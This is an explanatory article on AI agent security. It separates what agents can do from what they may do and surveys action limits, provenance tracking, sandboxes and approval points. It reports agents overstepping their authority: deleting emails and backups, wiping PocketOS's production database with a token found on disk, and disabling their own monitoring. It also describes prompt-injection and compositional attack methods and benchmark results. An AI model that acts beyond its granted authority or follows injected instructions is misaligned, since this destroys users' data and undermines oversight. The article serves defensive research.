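# Separating capability from authority in AI agents: action limits, human approval, event logs and rollback

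## What an AI agent can do and what it is allowed to do

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. Its capability is everything it is able to do, whether or not anyone permits it. Its authority is what a person or organisation has permitted it to do, including what it may act on and for how long. An agent's capability can easily exceed its authority. For example, an agent connected to a company's payment system can issue any refund the system will accept, even if the company meant it to issue only some of them. Developers therefore try to enforce permissions outside the model. They write rules that check each action, ask a person or another model to approve the risky ones, record what happened and prepare ways to undo it.

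In computer security, the word "capability" has an older and different meaning. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder defined it as an unforgeable ticket that lets its holder use whatever object the ticket names. The modern version of that ticket, more plainly called a permission token, is a signed, short-lived record that allows one kind of action on one resource. A model can be extremely capable in the ordinary sense and hold no permission tokens.

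### How an agent acts

Take a shop whose customer-service agent reads incoming emails and can issue refunds. A customer writes that a 40-dollar kettle arrived cracked. The agent's work then goes round in a loop:

1. The harness, which is the ordinary code around the model, assembles a prompt. It contains the shop's instructions, the customer's email and a description of each tool, say one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds.
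2. The model produces text. Part of that text is a tool call, a request that a named piece of software run with stated arguments, such as a lookup of the kettle order.
3. The harness finds the tool with that name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. Where the tool belongs to an outside service, the harness presents a credential, for example a secret key that the payment company accepts as proof that the request comes from the shop.
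4. The harness adds the result to the prompt and the model produces its next piece of text. This goes on until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops it.
5. If one of the calls along the way is a refund of 40 dollars, the payment company moves the money. That is an effect, a lasting change in the world outside the model.

The model only produces text. The harness moves money by turning that text into a request and attaching the shop's key. In this simple design, the model never receives the key. Many coding agents, however, can run commands on a developer's own computer, so they can open any files there that contain keys.

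Reading the case, proposing a refund and being allowed to pay it are separate matters. To read the case, the agent needs access to the email and the order, which the shop can grant narrowly or widely. Proposing a refund takes skill, because the agent has to work out what the customer wants, find the right order and write a valid call. A bad proposal costs the shop nothing as long as something can block it before payment. The shop decides whether the agent may pay, and might let it refund up to 50 dollars on recent orders and send everything else to a clerk. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction with a stock-market example, in which a research agent can write a valid order to a broker but isn't authorized to place it. The paper also separates feasibility from authority. The kettle refund will fail if the bank account is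 empty, but having enough money in the account doesn't give anyone permission to pay it.

Many agents carry out the actions a model proposes without separately checking whether they are allowed. *AGENTCAP* (2026), which sets out a design for adding this check, describes tool-using agents as collapsing the separation between proposing an action and authorising it. Checking the form of a call does not restore that separation. A harness can reject a refund of "forty" where the tool expects a number, but a correctly formatted account number could belong to the customer or to a thief. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three agent frameworks and found that none checked such values against a policy by default. Mellafe Zuvic concludes that a harness that accepts the model's arguments because they are well formed has left the decision about permission to the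 model.

### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

The problem and the ideas engineers bring to it are much older than language models. Under least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can do. They added that it also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects that a privilege has been misused. For the refund agent, the principle would mean a key that can issue refunds but cannot change the bank account that receives the shop's takings, and a lookup tool that can open only the order under discussion.

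With language models, a further reason is that agents tend to use the access available to them. *OverAct* (2026) measured how far agents went beyond the information that a user's explicit request strictly required, across seven models from four families. The excess grew with the number of available tools, though less than proportionally, and rose sharply as requests became vaguer.

Ambient authority is permission that applies to every request a program makes, without the program having to specify which permission it is using. The shop's payment key is an example, because every refund call uses it, no matter whose words led to the call. Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* uses a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, to show what can go wrong.

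Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. Its engineers gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and a user who had learned the name of the billing file entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had permission to write to the directory. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

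Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the user who ran it and another from the licence, and it could not specify which one to use when it opened a file. He thought a check for forbidden file names was inadequate because it would need a new entry for every sensitive file, and some users had good reason to write into that directory. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but then found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to give the compiler a permission token for the statistics file and have the user supply another for the debugging output. Such a token both identifies a file and allows writing to it, so a user without one for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it. University of Texas lecture slides on the case, *Confused Deputy*, attribute the fault to "too much ambient authority".

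The refund agent is in the same position as the compiler. The shop's key corresponds to the compiler's licence, and a customer's email corresponds to the file name that the user typed. If an email asks for the refund to go to another account and the model writes the call accordingly, the payment company pays because the key is valid, without anyone having broken into anything.

The agent is in a worse position than the compiler, which received the file name in a slot reserved for file names. A language model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one run of text, and it may treat a sentence in the email as an order. This is called prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a web page, file or message as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison describes it as someone smuggling malicious instructions to an agent inside content from elsewhere. An attacker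 can attempt this with just the shop's email address and no access to its software.

Mellafe Zuvic summarises a test of 27 models with simulated tools, in which the text the models read included a request for a forbidden action, presented as a necessary part of the task. The 12 cheaper models, of the kind suited to high-volume work such as customer service, attempted the forbidden action in an average of 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Results varied widely within both groups, so a model's price is a poor guide to its resistance to such requests.

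Hardy's remedy applies fairly directly here. The shop can issue a token that allows one refund of up to 40 dollars to the card that paid for the kettle. Even if a malicious email changes what the model proposes, the token still allows only that refund.

### Why ability should not confer permission

One reason to separate capability from authority is that a model cannot know everything that bears on a refund. A clerk may have refunded the kettle by telephone an hour ago, the fraud team may have frozen the customer's account, or the owner may have decided this morning that only managers are allowed to refund clearance goods. None of that is in the email. The shop could give the model some of this information, but somebody still has to decide who is allowed to refund what, however well the model reads emails.

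Models also misjudge how far a request extends when nobody is trying to trick them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with an invented user, Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. The deleted emails turn out to be promotions, so Emily has lost nothing of value, but she asked only for suggestions and the agent made the decision for her.

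To find out how often this happens, the researchers collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding what their users had asked for and developed them into 286 tasks. Each task ran in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, where the agent could take either the permitted route or the forbidden one. The researchers note that being able to delete files there does not give an agent permission to do so. Four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, worked through every task in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of runs, the agent did something that the task's written terms put outside its authority. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

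The tasks were based on known failures and put pressure on the agent, so 19.2% is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary office use. The comparisons within the experiment are more informative. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, one version contained a malicious injection and the other contained ordinary, harmless pressure from sources such as a user's settings, old notes or messages from colleagues. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the injection and 23.5% of runs without it. Willison worries more about injection than about accidents, and he may still be right, because an attacker picks the most damaging action available while an accident is usually minor. But a defence designed only to stop attackers would miss many failures that involve no attack.

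The Emily case also shows how an agent can read a routine instruction too broadly. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish. Another was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system, and three of the four agents deleted it. They were capable of deleting files and completed the task as worded, but they misjudged how much authority they had been given when asked to "tidy".

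The same researchers ran paired versions of their tasks that differed only in whether the prompt contained a paragraph spelling out what the user consented to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the paragraph and in none with it. Stating the scope plainly evidently helps, but users rarely list everything that is off limits, and the model still has to interpret what the prompt says. In October 2026, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reported two cases in which OpenAI's agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

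### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry), a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

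According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of stored data, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token only to add and remove the web addresses of PocketOS's services, but Railway's systems accepted it for any operation, including deleting volumes. A single request, with no confirmation step, removed the production data in nine seconds.

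The deletion also erased the backups that Railway kept with the volume, and the most recent copy that Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers were arriving at rental desks to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, with confirmation from both companies, that Railway later recovered the data.

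Railway's account agrees with Crane's about the sequence of events but not about how far the token could have been restricted. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, replying for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said that customers could create tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and even one environment within it, and that this token had the widest scope available. He conceded that the process for creating tokens had not made the choice obvious. The two accounts therefore contradict each other on environments, and a token limited to staging would probably have saved the production data. Crane seems to be right about operations. The stored tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in where they work, and nothing in his description suggests that a customer could have created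 one that could manage web addresses but not delete a volume.

The agent was able to write a valid deletion request, and the token it found allowed any action in the account. Crane had meant the token to carry authority only over web addresses, and the task gave the agent authority only for a repair in staging. Neither limit affected what happened, because Railway's systems checked only whether the token was genuine. This differs from Hardy's case in that no outsider gave the agent a name, but the weakness is the same ambient authority, because anyone who finds a token on a disk can use it for any purpose.

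When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This "confession", the focus of much of the coverage, is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question that invited an admission. Better evidence comes from Crane, who independently confirms that his project's configuration contained explicit safety rules and that they did not prevent the request. He concluded that instructions in a prompt are advisory, and that the token system and the software that carries out destructive operations must enforce the limits.

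### The case for trusting a better model

Limits on an agent can slow work down. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this leads to approval fatigue, where people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that the prompts also keep users from starting a large job and leaving it to run. A sandbox avoids the prompts, but someone has to configure it for every new thing the agent should be able to do. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories and so not a neutral source, describes a developer who started an agent at 10 p.m. with fewer permission prompts. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes.

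Fixed rules are also crude. A 50-dollar limit blocks a refund for a 60-dollar lamp that clearly arrived broken, but allows a fraudulent 45-dollar claim. A model that has read the order history and looked at the photographs could do better in both cases. The objection is that if models keep improving, the limit will eventually do more harm than the model's mistakes would. This may already be true for individual refunds.

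Crane expected vendors to tell him that he should have used a better model, and he answered that he had been using the best one on sale. One incident cannot settle whether more capable models keep to their limits better, but several groups have since measured this. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route that took some effort and a tempting shortcut that the agent had no authority to take. Models that completed at least 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. The Llama models, which completed between 27% and 63%, overstepped in fewer than 18%.

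Some of that restraint is just inactivity. The Llama model with the lowest rate of overstepping, about 3%, also failed to finish most of its tasks, so it had fewer chances to overstep. Most tasks did not require the stronger models to overstep, because for 86% of the tasks the researchers analysed, at least one run by some model finished the job without doing so. Cao and colleagues designed the test as a stress test full of temptations, so its percentages also don't show how often models overstep in daily use.

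Zhang and colleagues found no relation between completing tasks and overstepping. This is weak evidence either way, because three of their four models completed about 95% of the tasks, so completion rates varied too little to show much of a relation. They did find that extra reasoning made no overall difference to the rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The product a model runs in can matter much more. In tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs depending on the product, and the low figures came from a product that stops to ask before continuing.

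The evidence so far gives no reason to expect models that are more skilled at tasks to be more restrained, although flagship models resist injected instructions better on average. Future models might be different, because developers could train them directly to stay within bounds, and that training might work.

Even if a shop had a model that judged refunds better than any clerk, the shop would still have to decide what the model is allowed to do, as it does for people. A clerk with twenty years of faultless refunds may not approve one above her limit. If she does, she has overstepped, even when the customer deserved the money. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline reservation agent who may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. He is able to print the list of everyone with a booking, but the airline might not allow it, because it wants a police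 request for that list to reach the level of management that should answer it.

How well an agent would make a decision is a separate question from whether the decision is its to make. The legal definition of agency that Zhang and colleagues quote concerns the second question: one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and subject to their control. If the agent's own judgement were enough to give it permission, that person would have no control over it. The user or the shop may also have to answer for what the agent did, which is hard if they could not know the extent of its commitments in advance.

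Competence is still an excellent reason to grant authority. If an agent has handled a thousand small refunds well, the shop might reasonably raise its limit from 50 dollars to 200, and a shop that never raises the limit is wasting money. But the shop chooses the size of the increase and can reverse it. The objection is really about how much authority to grant, and it has force because a busy shop will soon abandon a limit that sends every second case to a clerk.

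## Checking each action against fixed limits

The simplest way to restrict a refund agent is to limit which tools it has. If the harness offers no tool for changing the shop's bank details, the model has no call it can propose to change them. But a refund tool still accepts any amount and destination the model writes. To allow a refund of 40 dollars to the customer's card and refuse one of 4,000 dollars to a stranger's, the shop needs an action limit, a rule on which calls may run and with which arguments. Software outside the model must enforce this rule.

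### Choosing tools and checking calls

Mellafe Zuvic's June 2026 audit examined LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, two general frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three packages restrict which tools an agent can use, but by default they don't check the argument values in its tool calls.

In LangChain, developers can attach code that observes each call, but no value this code returns is guaranteed to stop the call. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists, then passes it whatever arguments the model wrote. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and works with keys that Stripe restricts to certain operations. Within those limits, it forwards the customer and amount the model chose.

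To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a scripted model output requesting that a mock merchant's payout account be changed to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change. A developer could have added a check or a human approval step, so the audit describes only the packages' defaults. It also covered only public code, and Stripe's servers may run further checks.

### Two refunds through ScopeGate

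ScopeGate, the control that Mellafe Zuvic proposes, is a short piece of ordinary code between the model and the tools. No model takes part in its decisions. It goes through these steps in order:

1. It looks for the tool in a policy that the operator, here the shop, has written. If the tool isn't there, it refuses the call.
2. For each argument the policy restricts, it checks that the value is on a list of permitted values.
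3. For payments and refunds, it checks that the amount is a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy demands protection against duplicates, it checks that the harness has supplied an idempotency key, a unique label that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request.
5. It allows the call if every check has passed. Any other outcome, including an error in the checking code, counts as refusal.

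Suppose the shop's policy lists the refund tool, sets a ceiling of 50 dollars and requires a key. Before the model reads the email about the cracked kettle, the shop's own code finds the order and adds the card used to pay for it to the list of permitted destinations. The model proposes refunding 40 dollars to that card, and the harness attaches a key. ScopeGate confirms that the tool and card are on their lists, the amount is within the ceiling and the key is present, so the refund goes ahead.

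Suppose the email contains an injected instruction and the model proposes sending 40 dollars to a different account. The policy still allows the tool, but the account is not on the list, so ScopeGate refuses at step 2 without checking the amount. This works only if the model cannot influence the list, so Mellafe Zuvic requires every part of the policy to come from data the operator controls and to stay fixed for the whole conversation. If the agent could add "verified" accounts, it would add the attacker's as readily as it proposed sending money there.

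ScopeGate's duplicate check confirms only that a key is present, so the payment service has to recognise repeated requests. If the harness makes a new key when the model repeats a refund request, the customer gets two refunds.

An early version of ScopeGate had a bug that shows why an error has to count as refusal. Computers have a special value, "not a number", for the result of an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. It never counts as greater than an ordinary number. The early version refused a call only if the amount was greater than the 50-dollar ceiling, so not-a-number passed. The current version checks that the amount is a finite number within the range, and not-a-number fails that test. A crash in the checking code also has to count as refusal. Otherwise, an attacker without a permitted account could get a call through by sending an input that crashes the check.

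Mellafe Zuvic tested the corrected version with 48 prepared attacks, including misspelled tool names, invisible characters in account numbers and missing keys. None got through. In another test, a model acting as the attacker saw the reason for each refusal and had 40 attempts to get past ScopeGate. It made 29 unauthorised calls, all of which ScopeGate refused. Of the remaining attempts, nine were malformed and two were legitimate. ScopeGate refused none of the 10 legitimate calls made by two other models.

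These are small tests by the tool's own designer, with one attacking model and a limited number of attempts. The ten legitimate calls are especially weak evidence that the gate rarely refuses legitimate requests. Even if they were a random sample of a shop's traffic, a gate that wrongly refused a quarter of all legitimate calls would allow ten in a row about one time in eighteen. The attack results are more persuasive, mainly because it is easy to see why the method works. Code that compares an account number with a short list leaves little room for error, though much more can go wrong in deciding what belongs on the list.

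### A permitted tool with an attacker's argument

The shop knew the right card before the agent started, but often nobody knows the right recipient in advance. A user might ask an agent to pay 100 dollars to the recipient named on a bill, without having entered that recipient anywhere. If a malicious message persuades the agent to pay Mallory instead, the tool and the amount still match the request. Hiding unneeded tools doesn't help, because the task needs the payment tool. *Sapien* (2026) makes the general point that a list of permitted tools blocks an attack only if the attacker needs a tool that the task doesn't.

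*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes a system that sets the limits before the agent reads anything an attacker could have tampered with. A separate model receives only the user's request and a set of reviewed tool descriptions, and produces a list of permissions. Each permission names a tool, limits how many times the agent may use it, and specifies where every sensitive argument must come from. An argument may have to match a value in the request or appear in the output of a particular source. The agent may be left to choose arguments that carry no authority, such as the wording of a note. Ordinary code then compares each proposed call with the list.

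For the bill, the list would allow one payment of 100 dollars to a recipient found in the file the user named. A payment to BillPay, the company on the bill, passes and uses up the permission, so a second payment to BillPay fails. A payment to Mallory fails because that name came from another message. But if the attacker can alter the bill itself, a payment to Mallory also passes.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted injections. With the model Qwen3-max, attacks succeeded in 21.2% of cases without protection and in none with ToolFence. When no attack was present, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Most of the protection came from the checks on arguments. On another benchmark, with a different model, removing these checks raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%.

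The initial list can omit a step the task turns out to need, such as searching a drive for a file before attaching it. ToolFence then asks another isolated model whether to add a permission. On that second benchmark, the agent completed 35.8% of tasks under attack without these additions and 44.3% with them, compared with 40.1% with no protection. Attackers can also target the additions. Another benchmark uses long attacks that spread their instructions over many records, so that a malicious step looks like a necessary part of the work, and 29.4% of these attacks still succeeded against Qwen3-max. Li and colleagues attribute some of these failures to the reviewing model granting permissions that were too broad.

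*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also uses a model to write rules about tools and arguments, but revises them after each step as new information arrives. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and send the user the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the rules have to expand. When the agent later learns the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow messages only to that name.

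An attacker would also want to expand the rules, so Progent checks every revision with a solver, a program that can determine whether the new rules permit any call the old ones did not. Progent automatically applies revisions that only narrow the rules, but those that widen them need approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of revisions needed approval. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, and attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent kept its ability to complete tasks. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

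### Tracking where information came from

ToolFence and Progent let the agent read untrusted text, then check the actions it proposes. CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Both build on Willison's suggestion of using two models: a planner that can call tools but does not read untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools.

CaMeL's planner turns the user's request into a program, which special software runs step by step. The software tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. The plan cannot change in response to what the tools return. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which is more flexible. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists the people allowed to read it. These labels follow the data. Anything made from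 both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

FIDES checks the labels before each tool call. A rule for payments might require that no untrusted data influenced the decision to pay. A rule for messages might require that every recipient is allowed to read the contents.

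Under the payment rule, a refund agent that read a customer's email directly could never issue the refund. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable, a named container that the planner can pass around without reading its contents. The planner can ask the quarantined model a question about the email, such as whether the customer reports a broken item, and restrict the answer to yes or no. The shop could accept a one-word answer as safe enough to act on. An attacker might turn a no into a yes, and a customer might lie about the item, but neither could fit a new account number into the answer.

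On AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its rule checks switched off. With the checks on, the benchmark's own scoring counted three successes, and Costa and colleagues concluded after inspecting them that none was real. The cost in completed tasks was large:

| Percentage of tasks completed, no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
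|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four groups, completion fell from about 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES, partly because GPT-4o handled variables poorly. In the travel tasks, FIDES reached 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model. The security result benefited from labels based on the benchmark's attacks. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack used it, and nobody running a real agent has that information.

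CaMeL appears to hinder ordinary work more. In Li and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-max, it blocked every AgentDojo attack but completed 43.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.3% for the unprotected agent. It also took almost 13 times as long as the unprotected agent, while ToolFence took 1.63 times as long. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks on a wider set of tasks but completed 31.0% of the work. It completed nothing for the agents that handled GitHub, shopping and daily life, because its planner could not write out the whole flow of data in advance. These figures come from researchers with competing designs, so their exact sizes are somewhat uncertain, but an inability to replan would lead to low completion rates like these.

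Tracking provenance may not inherently cause these losses. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes a newer design, GAAP, that performed about as well as an unprotected agent on AgentDojo. GAAP's structure caused failures in about 4% of tasks. But the test assumed the user approved every data disclosure, so it didn't measure the burden of asking for approval.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to how researchers usually measure this drawback. A company worried about injection would have a person approve each consequential action by an unprotected agent, so agents should be compared by how much they can finish without approvals. With o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks without needing to ask. FIDES finished 50.1%,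 and a version whose planner knew the rules in advance finished 59.1%.

This is a good argument when the alternative is constant approval and injection is the reason for requiring it. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that label checks do not catch a model that misunderstands its user. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under injection, so a company would still need another control for cases that don't involve injection.

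A call can also be wrong when all its values come from trusted sources. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is a trusted source, but the user didn't authorise that recipient. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) includes 50 test cases of this sort, and a check based only on provenance let all 50 through. A simplified imitation of CaMeL's check, which required each value to appear word for word in the request, blocked all 50 but also refused 16 of 50 legitimate tasks because the user had named a person or service by a nickname.

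Their own system, IntentFlow, checks each sensitive argument against both its source and a structured record of what the user asked for. It blocked all 50 wrong calls and allowed all 50 legitimate ones. It used a hand-made directory to translate phrases such as "my manager" into addresses, and the test supplied a prepared record of each user's intentions, so no model had to extract one. The result shows that knowing what the user authorised provides information that the source alone cannot. It is much weaker evidence of how reliably software can extract that information from a casual request.

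### Sandboxes, caps and rate limits

Some limits, such as a sandbox's restrictions on what a program can reach, apply regardless of what a request means or why it was made. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a sandbox in which the operating system lets the agent's process see only a working folder and connect only to listed network addresses, and withholds credentials unless someone grants them explicitly. Many agents run with far more access. According to Li, Huang and colleagues in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), whatever the model outputs runs by default with the full authority of the computer's user.

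In the PocketOS case, the agent found a powerful token in a file unrelated to its task. A sandbox that hid the file would have kept the agent from finding the token, but a sandbox that exposed the whole project folder might not have hidden it. Blocking connections to the hosting company's management service would also have stopped the deletion, but it would have blocked any legitimate repair made through that service too.

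The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites IsolateGPT, which keeps an agent's third-party components apart while adding less than 30% to the running time of most tested queries. The survey also describes ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use web browsers. ceLLMate checks the requests that the browser sends instead of trying to interpret clicks, because a click can change something on a website only by causing a request to the site's server.

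Sandboxes can also separate work into stages. A task may legitimately need both internet access and untrusted text, so a single sandbox for the whole task would have to allow the combination an attacker wants. *Sandlock* (2026) proposes reading the untrusted text in a step with no network connection, then running a later step that has a connection but no access to the text.

Spending caps limit the total damage when each payment looks acceptable. ScopeGate's ceiling applies to one refund at a time, so an agent could issue 40-dollar refunds all day without exceeding it. With a daily cap of 500 dollars, the shop would allow twelve and refuse the thirteenth. The software must keep the day's total where the agent cannot reset it, and must check the total and reserve the money in a single operation. Otherwise, two simultaneous 40-dollar refunds could both be approved when the total is 460 dollars,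 bringing it to 540. ToolFence reserves uses of a permission in this way before it runs a call.

A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given time. It gives staff a chance to notice a loop of refunds, but it does little when a single action can cause the harm, as with the PocketOS agent, which needed only one request. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, warns that limits tuned to human speed may react too slowly to agents. An agent with access to a database and an outside connection can read a table and send it out before a monitor designed for people has finished measuring its activity. The checks therefore have to run before each action takes effect.

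### Where fixed limits fail

Many intended limits are never built into the software that could enforce them. Developers often write security rules in files that the harness loads into the prompt. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) summarises research in which 84% to 96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the harness.

Rules that software enforces can still be too broad. *Sapien*, which describes a system that generates rules for each task, examined the attacks its rules would still permit if an attacker had complete control of the agent. Sometimes a rule covered a whole folder when it could have covered one file, so an attacker could alter the other files. This accounted for 16% of the remaining attacks on one benchmark and 1.8% on AgentDojo. On both benchmarks, more than 80% of the remaining attacks used calls that could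 be distinguished from harmless ones only by their meaning. For instance, a rule can restrict an email to the right recipient and still let through a false statement in the body. Ameur and colleagues found the same gap in IntentFlow, which let through none of 134 attacks on arguments such as recipients and file paths, but 24 of 32 attacks on content such as subject lines and event descriptions.

Users can also authorise an attack without realising it. In one of ToolFence's test tasks, the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The check on the number's source passed because the number came from the user, and no check of that type could have caught the attack.

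Checking each action separately can also miss harm caused by a combination of permitted actions. An agent may need to read customer records and send email, but emailing those records to a stranger is a data leak. *AGATE* (2026) calls this a compositional attack, in which each operation can be legitimate and the harm lies in their order, arguments or authorisation. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) cites earlier research that built attacks from prompts that each scored below 2% for harmfulness. The full sequences succeeded more than 90% of the time across eight models. *ToolGuardian* (2026) found that checking single calls was the easier part of its tests. When the researchers removed the rules connecting data sources to destinations, the system still judged individual calls correctly but began to miss harmful combinations.

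One response is to check each action against what the agent has already done. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes keeping a history of action types outside the agent and refusing any action that would complete a forbidden sequence. The paper proves that this prevents every prohibited outcome if the list of forbidden sequences covers them all, but that condition is hard to meet. For example, a shop can't simply forbid sending email after reading customer records, because its refund agent has to do both to answer a customer. The rule would have to specify whose records and which recipient, and each refinement could leave out a case that should be forbidden.

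Silverlock proposes removing permissions as the work proceeds. In his example, a finance agent collects a payment report, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. The harness closes the connections to the payment company and its support desk before it releases the report to the agent. A later ledger entry contains an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case, and the harness refuses because that route no longer exists. The summary has a fixed format with numbers and no free text, so the agent can't hide the history there. The proposal has no measured results, and Silverlock expects broad restrictions of this kind to block some harmless work too.

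None of these checks can stop an action that bypasses them. Progent can run as a separate service between an agent and its external tools, so the user doesn't have to change the agent's code, but Shi and colleagues note that it then cannot control tools built into the agent. *AGATE* notes that the harness can check a proposed call but not everything the call sets in motion. For example, a coding agent might have permission to edit files and run a project's tests. If it writes a test that deletes a folder, the harness registers only a permitted edit and a permitted test run. This is a reason to combine checks on calls with a sandbox, which would also restrict the test program. Silverlock likewise recommends enforcing limits both in the harness, which can inspect a call's arguments, and in the network, which can stop a program from opening its own connection.

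Fixed limits can still block legitimate work. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to pay a bill. Under FIDES, reading the file makes the work untrusted and blocks the payment. The designers intended this, because a genuine instruction in a file looks the same from the outside as a planted one. In another test by Ameur and colleagues, on the addresses of online services, IntentFlow blocked every attack but completed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests. When it referred unclear cases to the user instead of refusing them, it completed 28 and the attacks still failed, though the researchers assumed that the user always answered correctly.

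## Choosing which actions need approval in sensitive settings

IntentFlow did much better when it could refer unclear cases to a user who was always available and always right. A real organisation has to limit how often the agent asks for help, so it sorts the agent's actions in advance. Some run freely, and others run within limits like those just described. Riskier actions wait at an approval point, where work stops until a person or a reviewing model (a separate model that judges the action instead of a person) allows or refuses them. The rest are forbidden even with approval, and a member of staff who wants one done has to do it from their own account.

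### Four tests for sorting an action

The most important test is whether anyone can undo the action. Staff can restore a moved file in seconds, but they can't take back an email that a customer has read. They can offset many other effects without erasing them, as a refund offsets a charge. Whether an action can be undone also depends on the system. A company can recover a deleted database if it keeps a separate backup, but the PocketOS deletion also erased the attached backups.

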